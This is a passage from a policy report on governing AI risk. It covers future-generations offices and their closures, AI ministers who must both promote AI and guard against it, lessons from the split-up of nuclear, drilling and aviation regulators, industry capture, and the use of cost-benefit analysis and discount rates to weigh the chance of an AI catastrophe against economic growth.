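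A government can weaken an office by underfunding it, as happened in Malta. The country's Guardian of Future Generations is a commission of five, and all its members resigned in April 2015 because they could not do their job with the resources they had. The commission had no regular members again until December 2016. Rose reports that the resignations led to more money and staff, but Rose and Hoffmann put the budget at just 70,000 euros a year and note that the ministry's annual reports often list no activities by the Guardian.

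The clearest merger is Hungary's, which turned an independent ombudsman into a deputy at the start of 2012. Fülöp resigned that September. But belonging to a larger body is not always harmful. Canada's commissioner has always been part of the Auditor General's office and depends on it for staff and money, but also shares its power to audit. The effect of belonging to a larger body depends heavily on whether its head wants the work done.

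The quietest way to close an office is to leave its post vacant, which also makes the date of closure hard to pin down. Rose's coding sheet dates the closure of Israel's commission to 2005. The commissioner's term ended in 2006, Krajnyák dates the abolition to 2007, and Rose and Hoffmann say the post stayed vacant until its official abolition in 2010. In France, the president of the Council for the Rights of Future Generations resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and the government did not refill the posts after the first term, although the decree that created the council stayed in force until 2003. A government can also leave an office empty from the start. The Balearic Islands passed a law providing for a future-generations commission in 2023, after a citizens' petition, but had still not set it up when Averchenkova and colleagues wrote about it in 2026.

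### What the offices cost

Rose and Hoffmann give budgets for five offices. The table shows these in euro cents per resident, based on rough population figures for the period and not adjusted for inflation.

| Office | Budget per year | Staff | Cents per resident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: commissioner | €400,000 | Up to 4 | 6 | Closed |
| Hungary: ombudsman | About €600,000 | 35 | 6 | Reduced to a deputy |
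| Wales: commissioner | €1.9 million | 27 | 60 | Active |
| Malta: guardian | €70,000 | A secretary | 12 | Active |
| Finland: committee | €70,000, plus staff costs | 4 | 1, plus staff costs | Active |

Rose and Hoffmann convert Hungary's 160 million forints to just under 1 million euros, but at 2008–2010 exchange rates the sum was closer to 600,000 euros.

Per resident, the Welsh office costs about ten times as much as the Israeli or Hungarian one did, and it has outlived both. This makes it less likely that cost was the main reason for closing the Israeli office, even though members of the Knesset complained about the expense. An office with a small budget can still be unstable, as the resignations in Malta show.

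On budgets like these, an office could also afford little expertise on AI. The Welsh budget is the largest of the five, though it has fallen from a peak of £1.8 million to about £1.6 million, and the office's 27 staff cover subjects ranging from public health to the Welsh language. The same budget would have to pay for specialists who can assess AI models, and the office would have to compete with technology firms to hire them.

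### What the public would accept

Some researchers attribute the closure of strong offices to a lack of legitimacy. Von Knebel (2023), as summarised by Averchenkova and colleagues, argues that an office needs enough power to change decisions but can seem undemocratic if it has too much. The main examples are again Israel and Hungary. Von Knebel suggests involving the public regularly, for instance through small panels of citizens who deliberate on an issue.

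For *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria, Sweden and the United States. Respondents rated ten proposals, each described in a sentence or two.

A publicly funded council of experts was the most popular proposal in five countries and the fourth most popular in the United States. Respondents also liked reserving seats in parliament for people under 35, making parliament debate how a new law would affect future generations, and letting people sue the government on those generations' behalf. The two least popular proposals in every country were lowering the voting age to 15 and making future generations pay for measures that mostly benefit them.

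Lawsuits ranked second or third in four of the six countries. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public regards strong powers as illegitimate, and in Israel the recorded complaints came from members of parliament. But the survey did not ask about a strong office. Fairbrother described an ombudsman who could not force the government to change its actions, so it is impossible to tell whether a stronger one would have been more or less popular.

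Fairbrother also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four messages. One was that new ways of making long-term decisions could reduce catastrophic risks to humanity, and another was that people today would probably have to pay more. None of the messages had a detectable effect on support. Having people read a single sentence is a weak test, but the result gives ministers little reason to assume that mentioning catastrophe will increase support.

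Support for such institutions varied little between left and right, except in Sweden and to some extent Italy. In the United States, people on the right were somewhat more favourable. This suggests that cross-party support is achievable. The experts whom Averchenkova and colleagues interviewed mentioned such support more often than any other protection for an office. However, the Israeli and Hungarian offices both began with broad support in parliament, so that support would have to continue after the founding vote.

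The survey is a limited guide to politics. The respondents were paid members of online panels, and those in India and Nigeria were disproportionately young, urban and educated. They could also approve of a proposal without giving anything up. Someone who likes the idea of an expert council may not notice when a government stops funding one.

### Must an office choose between strength and survival?

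The evidence supports only a narrow version of this claim. In Rose's sample, only Israel's commissioner and Hungary's ombudsman could delay or suspend decisions, and neither office kept that power for long. This pattern is suggestive, but Hungary's wider constitutional reform could instead explain why its ombudsman lost the power.

Real power does not always endanger an office. The Welsh commissioner and the Belgian council can both make a government explain itself, and both still exist. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission and France's council had much less power, and both closed.

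Several other things could explain the pattern. Five of the nine closures in Rose's sample happened in 2010 or 2011, when many European governments were cutting spending after the financial crisis. The two strongest offices were also among the most independent, so politicians may have objected to an outsider with no party loyalty as much as to his powers. The Welsh guardian, the only strong one that has lasted, was also the only one to start in favourable conditions.

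Hungary offers the closest to a fair comparison because it has had both a stronger and a weaker office. The weaker deputy post that replaced the ombudsman has lasted more than three times as long. But the government that made this change stayed in power for most of that time, and it had little reason to abolish a post it had created. The changes of government in Hungary and Wales in 2026 are a better test of whether medium strength protects an office.

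Survival is also a flawed measure of success, because an office can last either because it is useful or because it never troubles anyone. Rose's scores don't show which, since they measure formal powers rather than results. Rose and Hoffmann credit Israel's commissioner with 93 successful legislative initiatives in a single term, some of them amendments to existing laws. If even a fraction of those would have failed without him, he may have achieved more in five years than some of the surviving councils have in 20.

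Among the powers an AI office could be given, a right to demand reasons for decisions has a better record than a right to stop them. But nobody has yet tried a right to stop decisions in a country with a stable constitution and a government that wanted the office to use it.

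## AI ministers who must promote AI and guard against it

Unlike most future-generations offices, a minister for AI starts with a team of officials and a say in cabinet decisions. The minister is usually also expected to help the AI industry grow, a task none of those offices had. A body that must both promote an industry and protect the public from it has a dual mandate. Governments gave similar mandates to the regulators of nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation decades before the first AI minister, and in each case they later tried to separate the two roles.

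### Britain, Canada, the Emirates and South Korea

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sits in the cabinet but ranks below the secretaries of state who run departments. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had given him "a seat at the cabinet table" because Britain took both the potential and the risks of AI seriously. He called public safety his "non-negotiable priority" and also said he wanted machines that would make British businesses more productive.

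The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) held the AI portfolio from 2023. Narayan's speech carried the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In late November, the AI Security Institute, the government's team for testing AI models, still described itself as part of DSIT on the page where its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter shows that the institute can address the Prime Minister without going through the AI minister.

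Safety has received a large share of recent British AI funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million more for the institute, which has over a hundred technical experts, and £165 million for work on biological threats. Two cyber-defence programmes bring the security total to £415 million of the £621 million that the Treasury itemised, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The rest goes to aims such as chip design and investment in British AI firms. But the two categories overlap. The Treasury justified the security spending partly as a way to reassure investors and "unlock growth", and £25 million of the cyber money is a fund for British innovators.

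Budgets also understate how much ministers promote AI, because they do it mostly by making private investment easier. Keir Starmer's government set a target of at least six gigawatts of AI-ready data centres by 2030 and created the AI Growth Zones. Neither costs the Treasury much, but the target gives a minister a number to reach, which Narayan's safety duty does not.

Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, took office in May 2025. He was a full cabinet member but had no department of his own, so he relied on officials in the industry department. Prime Minister Mark Carney sent all his ministers one shared mandate letter, and none of its seven priorities was about the risks of AI. Within weeks, Solomon said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Safety already received a small share of AI funding. Of the C$2.4 billion the previous government had set aside for AI in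 2024, about C$2 billion was for computing power and C$50 million, or 2%, was for a Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in 2017. He is a minister of state, and since 2020 his title has also covered the digital economy. In 2022 the government set out to raise the digital economy's share of non-oil output from 9.7% to 19.4% within ten years. Companies close to the state, such as G42 and MGX, are also major investors in AI. An Emirati minister who wanted to slow the industry would have to oppose part of his own government.

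South Korea gives the portfolio the highest rank of the four. In October 2025 it made its science and technology minister a deputy prime minister. Under the AI Basic Act, which that minister has overseen since it took effect in January 2026, the government must support the industry, and developers of the largest models must assess and reduce the models' risks. The ministry promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year. President Lee Jae-myung wants South Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and his government proposed about 10 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) of AI spending for 2026, triple the year before. South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in 2024 with plans for about 30 staff.

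### The American testing centre

The United States has no AI minister. A small unit of the Commerce Department is responsible for testing AI models, and the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, is supposed to promote American business. The unit began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Lutnick relaunched it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with tasks that included resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology by foreign governments. The Trump administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The unit, like the department on a much larger scale, must therefore both promote AI and guard against it.

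The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart (Associated Press story in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

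Responsibility has meanwhile spread across the government. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by the news site The Information, describes a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In October Trump also asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Clayton leads a White House "Super Intelligence Force" together with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. At least five senior officials therefore share the work, and none of them has catastrophic AI risk as a main job.

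Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register (2026) in June, combines promotion and protection in one sentence, which makes it US policy to promote "AI innovation and security" by working with the private sector. In the accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House also celebrates his removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies.

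The table compares the five countries, though the sums cover different periods and purposes.

| Country | Who holds the portfolio | Growth aim | Money for promotion | Money and staff for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Minister for AI, with a seat in cabinet | 6 GW of AI-ready data centres by 2030 | Up to £206m of the October 2026 package | £415m of the same package; over 100 technical experts at the institute |
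| Canada | Cabinet minister without a department | Wider adoption of AI | Most of C$2.4bn (2024) | C$50m for the safety institute |
| UAE | Minister of state | Digital economy at 19.4% of non-oil output | Large investment by state-linked firms | No separate figure known |
| South Korea | Deputy prime minister | A place among the top three AI powers | Most of about 10tn won proposed for 2026 | About 30 planned staff |
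| United States | Commerce secretary, with several White House officials | Continued global leadership in AI | Mainly deregulation and help with exports | $10m a year for the testing centre |

### Three bills that keep the regulator in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement with a proper regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills, none of which is law. All three would create the regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

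Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under both, independent organisations would test the models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes that version as meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

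The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

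All of these bills would put the regulator in a department that also promotes American business. A commerce secretary could have to decide whether to block an American AI product soon after promoting it abroad. The bills would at least make it easier to block the product, because the secretary could cite a test result and a legal power instead of relying on personal judgement.

The department has already taken AI models off the market without a new law. In June 2026 it issued an unexplained export-control directive that effectively forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press reports. The department lifted the ban later that month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. So a department that promotes an industry can still stop one of its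 products. But the administration had been fighting with Anthropic that spring, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety.

### Burnham's refusal to pause data centres

Britain is a clearer example of investment affecting a decision about AI. On 9 September 2026, Burnham rejected Labour MP Ian Lavery's call for a moratorium on new data centres, but ruled it out only "at this point". Lavery had wanted a pause until regulation caught up, as well as an infrastructure levy. Stan (2026) reports in *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* that Burnham wanted communities to see the benefits and pointed to the AI Growth Zones. As James noted, the government has treated data centres as critical infrastructure since 2024, so a pause would have delayed something it had already declared essential.

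The government repeated its position eight days later, in reply to Cottle-Hunkin's petition for a pause only outside the Growth Zones, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS* (BESS are large battery stores). In November the chancellor, John Healey, said the country had to develop more data centres but should avoid a "free-for-all" (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). He was ready to back those that brought community benefits and helped build public trust. The Welsh commissioner called for a pause of his own the same month.

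The economic case for refusing a pause was in dispute. On the day Burnham spoke, the think tank Verdant estimated that planned data centres would create about a quarter of the permanent jobs that the industry projected. The trade body techUK and the government rejected Verdant's method. Even if Verdant is right, the data centres would still bring investment, construction work and tax revenue, so the estimate weakens the case for building them but does not refute it.

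Burnham did not weigh the risk of a catastrophe against this investment, because nobody had asked him to. Lavery spoke of job losses, misinformation and infrastructure, and the petition was about farmland, heritage and public health. A minister worried about losing control of AI would have faced the same promises of investment, and the argument against it would have been much less familiar.

### What happened when other regulators lost one of their duties

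The US Atomic Energy Commission is the classic case of a dual mandate. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and asked the commission both to encourage the new industry and to keep it safe. The conflict became public at hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, where some government experts testified that the commission's safety rules rested on weak evidence. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its research and weapons work to one new agency and reactor licensing to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

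Four years after the new regulator opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator. This is not very surprising, since the regulatory staff had come from the old commission. Congress can also bring promotion back by law, as it did in 2024 when it told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

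Japan separated the two duties only after a disaster. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament investigated the 2011 accident at Fukushima and called it man-made. It found that the agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off all electricity at the plant, yet the agency had not made the company fix the problem. The commission described this as regulatory capture.

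Japan then created a Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry, with a rule meant to stop its officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2024 the authority issued its first formal refusal of a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. The refusal is better evidence of the authority's independence than its formal structure is, but Japan had also tightened its safety standards, and almost any regulator would have been stricter after Fukushima.

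The US Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in April 2010 and caused a huge oil spill, the government split the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. All three still answered to the same cabinet member, the interior secretary.

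The smallest change was in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration had a legal duty to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation and made safety the highest priority. The legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not expect the agency to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to address the public's impression that the two duties conflicted.

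The agency still relied on manufacturers for much of its technical work, and Boeing employees carried out many of the checks on the company's own 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency's duty to promote aviation had ended more than 20 years earlier, but that change in the law had not addressed its dependence on Boeing's engineers.

Of these regulators, only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sits outside the cabinet departments, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before it. Japan moved its regulator to a different ministry, while the American drilling and aviation regulators stayed under the cabinet members who already oversaw them. Splitting an agency beneath an AI minister does not remove the minister's conflict between promoting AI and guarding against it if the minister still oversees both halves.

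### Do dual mandates cause the failures?

These four cases aren't enough to answer that question. Governments usually reorganise a regulator after a disaster or scandal, and an agency that did both jobs well for 50 years would attract little attention, so the famous examples of dual mandates are nearly all failures.

Christopher Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2017) addresses this problem by comparing many American agencies, including ones that had no disaster. Carrigan used the scores that the White House budget office gave about a thousand federal programmes under George W. Bush for their purpose, planning, management and results. Agencies that combined regulation with other tasks performed worse on average than agencies that specialised in one or the other.

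The comparison supports the usual suspicion of dual mandates, but the scores measure how well officials run a programme, which is only part of protecting the public. Congress may also give mixed tasks to agencies whose work would be difficult under any structure.

Carrigan found that the drilling agency's staff who collected money from oil companies and those who inspected rigs already worked in largely separate parts of the agency before the spill, so a conflict between the two tasks explains little. Presidents, members of Congress and much of the public had wanted more offshore oil for years, and the agency gave it to them. If he is right, a separate safety agency under the same political pressure might have made many of the same decisions.

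He also warns that splitting an agency can lose coordination, especially when its tasks depend on each other. An official who leases out the deep seabed needs to know whether companies can drill there safely, and an inspector needs to know where the next wells will be. Promoting AI and guarding against it are linked in a similar way. Suppose a developer wants land and a grid connection for a data centre where it will train its next model. If the officials who arrange these also work with the safety testers, they can ask for early access to the model in return. Testers in another agency may hear about the model only after the data centre is built, when the government has nothing left to offer.

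The trade-off therefore depends on how closely the two tasks are connected. Testing a model for dangerous abilities has little to do with teaching small firms to use AI, so a government could separate those with little loss. Planning, computing power and access to unreleased models are much harder to split.

### How industry capture could work

Industry can capture a regulator without bribing it. The regulator may come to depend on companies for what it needs to do its work, as AI testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

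The terms of that access have already moved in the developers' favour. In the June order, Trump asked them for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the £100 million that the government is putting into the lab. The credits will help the lab, which will need the best models to detect biological threats. But two firms whose models could help someone build a biological weapon will then supply much of the lab's resources. The lab is too new for anyone to know whether this will make its scientists more reluctant to criticise the two firms.

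People also move between the companies and the government. Bae Kyung-hoon ran LG's AI research before he became South Korea's science minister in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who founded Britain's institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025, though he said he would give the pay to charity. Neither move is evidence that anyone did the companies a favour. In a worse case, government investigators found in 2010 that an inspector at the drilling agency had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

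A government can also go too far in keeping out people from industry. Collin Burns, the director who lasted only days at the American centre, was a former Anthropic researcher. Sources told *The Washington Post* that the administration pushed him out because of that connection, according to Сизов. Few people outside the companies know how to test the most advanced models, so a ban on hiring from industry would leave a testing centre without enough of the skills it most needs. A milder approach, similar to Japan's rule against going back to the promoting ministries, would be to hire experts from companies but restrict where they can work next.

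Voluntary agreements create another kind of dependence, because a company can withdraw from them. In 2025 Britain's technology department signed non-binding agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered safety research and the use of AI in public services. The OpenAI agreement also covered possible investment in British infrastructure. An official who wanted to criticise OpenAI's safety tests would have known that colleagues were hoping for a data centre. There is no publicly known case of the British institute softening a finding to protect such an investment.

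The United States relies even more on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not explained how it would check that they were doing it. Officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing models in August but still had not published it in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The Super Intelligence Force has since taken a firmer step by telling developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, though auditors who depend on developers for their next contract have a reason to be lenient.

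Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or suppress the American centre's findings to please the industry. The centre has been silent, but the reason is unknown. OpenAI had asked for the centre to get more money and support, which is evidence against the idea that companies simply want weak testers. A company may prefer one competent federal centre to a long list of state regulators, or it may want the government to confirm its models are safe.

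Companies also try to write the rules themselves. In October *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Lobbying is legal and ordinary, and the public learned of this attempt quickly. The attempt would become capture if lawmakers adopted the text because they had nobody who understood the subject well enough to question it.

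### The case for one minister

Separating the two duties in cabinet would also have drawbacks. A minister responsible for attracting investment can offer a developer land, electricity or a government contract in return for earlier access to its models. A minister responsible only for AI safety could do no more than ask for it, unless parliament had given her legal powers. Responsibility for growth also gives a minister seniority. South Korea's science minister is a deputy prime minister because the government cares so much about the industry, and a minister with a small safety portfolio would probably rank lower and lose more arguments with the finance minister.

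Giving each duty to a different minister would also not settle the conflict between the duties. The ministers would take it to the prime minister, who also wants growth. Burnham's refusal of a moratorium shows that a head of government can want investment as much as any AI minister. With a single minister, parliament at least knows whom to blame if that minister balances the duties badly.

The American arrangement, in which several officials share responsibility for AI, adds to this case. So far it has produced a testing centre that has no permanent head and whose staff may have to answer to two parts of the government at once. The Trump administration's general dislike of regulation probably matters more than the number of officials, but the White House itself complained of poor coordination.

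The weakness of the single-minister model is that one minister weighs growth against safety inside her own office, where nobody else can see the reasoning. When two ministers disagree, their departments write to each other and colleagues hear both sides. A minister with both duties can settle the matter alone before it reaches the cabinet, and the investment figures she considers will usually be more concrete than the safety risks. If her officials also run the safety tests, she can decide how many of the bad results to share outside her department.

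That last problem has a narrower remedy than splitting the portfolio. A government could leave both duties with one minister but give the testers a legal basis, a protected budget and the right to publish without her permission. The minister would keep her bargaining power with developers and would still decide what to do about a dangerous model, but she could no longer keep the test results secret. These changes would not end the testers' dependence on the companies, a problem seen in the 737 MAX case. To end it, the testers would also need enough engineers of their own and a legal right to examine a model before its release.

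## Weighing a small chance of catastrophe against growth

A minister who has to promote AI and guard against its dangers needs a way to compare an investment worth billions with a disaster that will probably never happen. Finance ministries already have a method. Before officials pay for a flood wall, they estimate how many deaths it would prevent, assign a monetary value to each death prevented and compare the total with the cost of the wall. The same method works for an AI catastrophe, but several of the inputs are much harder to defend.

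### The sum and its inputs

A precaution is worth taking if:

(fall in probability) × (lives at risk) × (value of a statistical life) > cost

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government will spend to prevent one expected death. It reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks, not the price of any particular person. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, they would pay £2 million in total, and on average one fewer would die. British officials have used a figure of about £2 million for road safety.

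The United Kingdom has about 69 million people. A precaution that lowered the chance of losing all of them by 1 in 10,000 would save 6,900 lives in expectation, worth £13.8 billion at £2 million each. If it cost £3 billion, or about 0.1% of the country's yearly output, the benefit would far exceed the cost. It would break even if it lowered the chance by only about 1 in 46,000.

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter.

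| Version of the example | Value of a 1 in 10,000 cut | Cut needed to justify the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | £13.8 billion | 1 in 46,000 |
| £2.5 million per life, to allow for inflation | £17.3 billion | 1 in 57,500 |
| About £7.5 million per life, close to the American figure | £52 billion | 1 in 172,500 |
| £3 billion every year for ten years | £13.8 billion | 1 in 4,600 |
| Disaster kills 1% of the population | £138 million | 1 in 460 |

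The last row matters most for AI. A disaster that killed 690,000 people in Britain would be among the worst in the country's history, yet to be worth the money, the precaution would have to reduce its probability by a hundred times as much as it would for extinction. Advocates who quote the figure for extinction are therefore using the case that is easiest to justify. However, a precaution such as better testing of AI models may protect against several kinds of disaster, and officials should then add the benefits together.

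The formula depends on how much a precaution lowers the risk, which can't be more than the risk itself. A 10% chance of disaster justifies no spending on prevention if no policy can change it, while a simple rule that would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance is worth up to £69 billion.

The sum also leaves out people in other countries, anyone not yet born and damage to property. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so counting foreigners equally would make the benefit well over 100 times as large. But the method becomes unreliable, and gives values that are too high, if officials apply it to large risks. It values all 69 million British lives at £138 trillion, or 46 years of national output, which nobody could pay.

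### Discounting in the Green Book

Officials also have to decide how much a future harm counts today. They use a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which they mark down future costs and benefits. When British departments propose significant public spending, they must follow HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book* (2013, last updated in October 2026). They should also use it to assess regulations, and the Welsh Government has adopted it too.

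The basic formula divides a benefit or harm in year *t* by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 3.5%, £1 of harm in 100 years counts as about 3p today. At 1.5%, it counts as about 23p, seven times as much.

For more than two decades the Treasury's main rate was 3.5%, which it built up from four numbers:

*r* = δ + μ*g* + *L* = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

Here δ is impatience, the preference for having something now instead of later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. μ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Together, μ and *g* reduce the weight of benefits to future people, whom the Treasury expects to be richer. The last term, *L*, is an allowance for catastrophe and other risks that appraisals normally leave out.

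HM Treasury explained that a high value for this allowance, *L*, means society should consume more in the near term, because something terrible may happen before it can enjoy the rest. That makes sense for a bridge, which will be no use if the country has been destroyed, but not for spending meant to make destruction less likely, because the formula treats the risk as fixed. If the Treasury had become more worried about catastrophe, it would have raised *L* and so placed a lower value on the long-term benefits of preventing one.

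The size of the allowance was also hard to interpret. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave 1% as the "probability of catastrophic risk", although *L* also included a premium because public benefits rise and fall with national income. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe would compound to 63% over a century, far higher than most published estimates.

The Treasury commissioned an independent review of the rate. In that review, *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) complained that *L* combined existential risk, individuals' risk of death and the risk of projects becoming obsolete in unspecified amounts. They recommended assuming lower growth of 1.5%, raising μ to 1.25 and adding a term of minus 0.5% for rare economic disasters. These changes gave a rate of 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign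 guidance.

Freeman and Groom kept 1% for *L* but gave it a new meaning, so the total for ordinary projects came to 3%. Most public projects are worth more in good times, as when a new railway carries more passengers in a boom. That makes them a little less valuable than projects that help when people are poor and each pound matters more. They therefore proposed a rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which protect society from severe shocks. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks.

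Backup systems that keep hospitals running through an AI-assisted cyberattack seem to fit this category. But Freeman and Groom would allow the lower rate only in exceptional cases, when a department persuades the Treasury. Their rates also fall over time, which makes a large difference over a century.

| Discount rate | Value today of £1 of harm in 10 years | Value today of £1 of harm in 100 years |
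|---|---|---|
| 3.5% throughout | 71p | 3p |
| 1.5% throughout | 86p | 23p |
| Review's ordinary rate, 3% falling to 2.25% | 74p | 8p |
| Review's social insurance rate, 1.5% falling to 0.75% | 86p | 34p |

The chancellor, John Healey, cut the main rate to 3% in his autumn Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. They may not have accepted the lower rate for social insurance.

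The change partly meets Anderson's call for longer time horizons in the manual. It will probably affect flood defences and forests more than AI. If an AI catastrophe is ten years away, the £13.8 billion benefit in the example is worth £10.3 billion today at 3% and £11.9 billion at 1.5%, and the precaution passes at either rate. By contrast, a tenfold error in the probability changes the benefit tenfold.

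A single discount rate may also be unsuitable for the largest AI decisions. Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to analyse "transformational" projects more fully, some of which could change the economy's growth rate. A national AI strategy would surely be one of these projects if it worked as ministers hope.

For harms that nobody can reverse, they prefer "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open. They make this point in a passage about the environment, where "extinction" mainly refers to species, but it applies just as well to AI. Suppose releasing a model for anyone to download would bring benefits of £1 billion, with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause £50 billion of damage. Releasing it now has an expected value of £500 million, so it passes the ordinary cost-benefit test. If three months of testing would cost £100 million and reliably find the flaw,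 waiting has an expected value of £890 million. The government can't get the model back once it is on thousands of computers, so an official who compares only "release" with "never release" misses the best option, which is to test first.

### The American rate went down and back up

In the United States, the White House budget office issues the two main sets of guidance on discounting, Circular A-4 for regulations and Circular A-94 for spending programmes. Under the 2003 version of A-4, agencies were to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, $1 of harm in 100 years counts as about a tenth of a cent today, and a harm ten years away counts for about half as much as one today.

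The Biden administration revised A-4 in November 2023. It dropped the 7% rate and set a default of 2%, to be updated every three years, with lower rates for the distant future that eventually fell to 1.1%, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from January 2025, and the budget office withdrew it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

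The withdrawal carried out a Trump executive order on deregulation. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the order brought back the 2003 version. In April, the budget office's director, Vought (2025), did the same for spending programmes. His memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored a text from 1992 and took effect immediately.

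If Congress passed one of the bills to regulate advanced AI, officials would probably have to assess the new rules under these circulars. A high discount rate would make it harder to justify measures that take effect slowly, such as training a generation of safety engineers, but it would not by itself make a rule against a near-term catastrophe unjustifiable. Technical guidance also gives future people little protection, since each administration changed the rate without a vote in Congress.

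### Why living people may be enough

Advocates of preventing catastrophe, especially "longtermists" concerned with humanity's long-term future, often appeal to the enormous number of people who might live after us. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think democratic governments should not rely on this argument. One reason is that many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Another is that, if trillions of future lives depend on our survival, the argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for even a minuscule fall in the risk of extinction.

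They propose using ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead and counting only people who are already alive. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The AI and pandemic figures are for existential catastrophe, so they leave out disasters from which humanity would recover.

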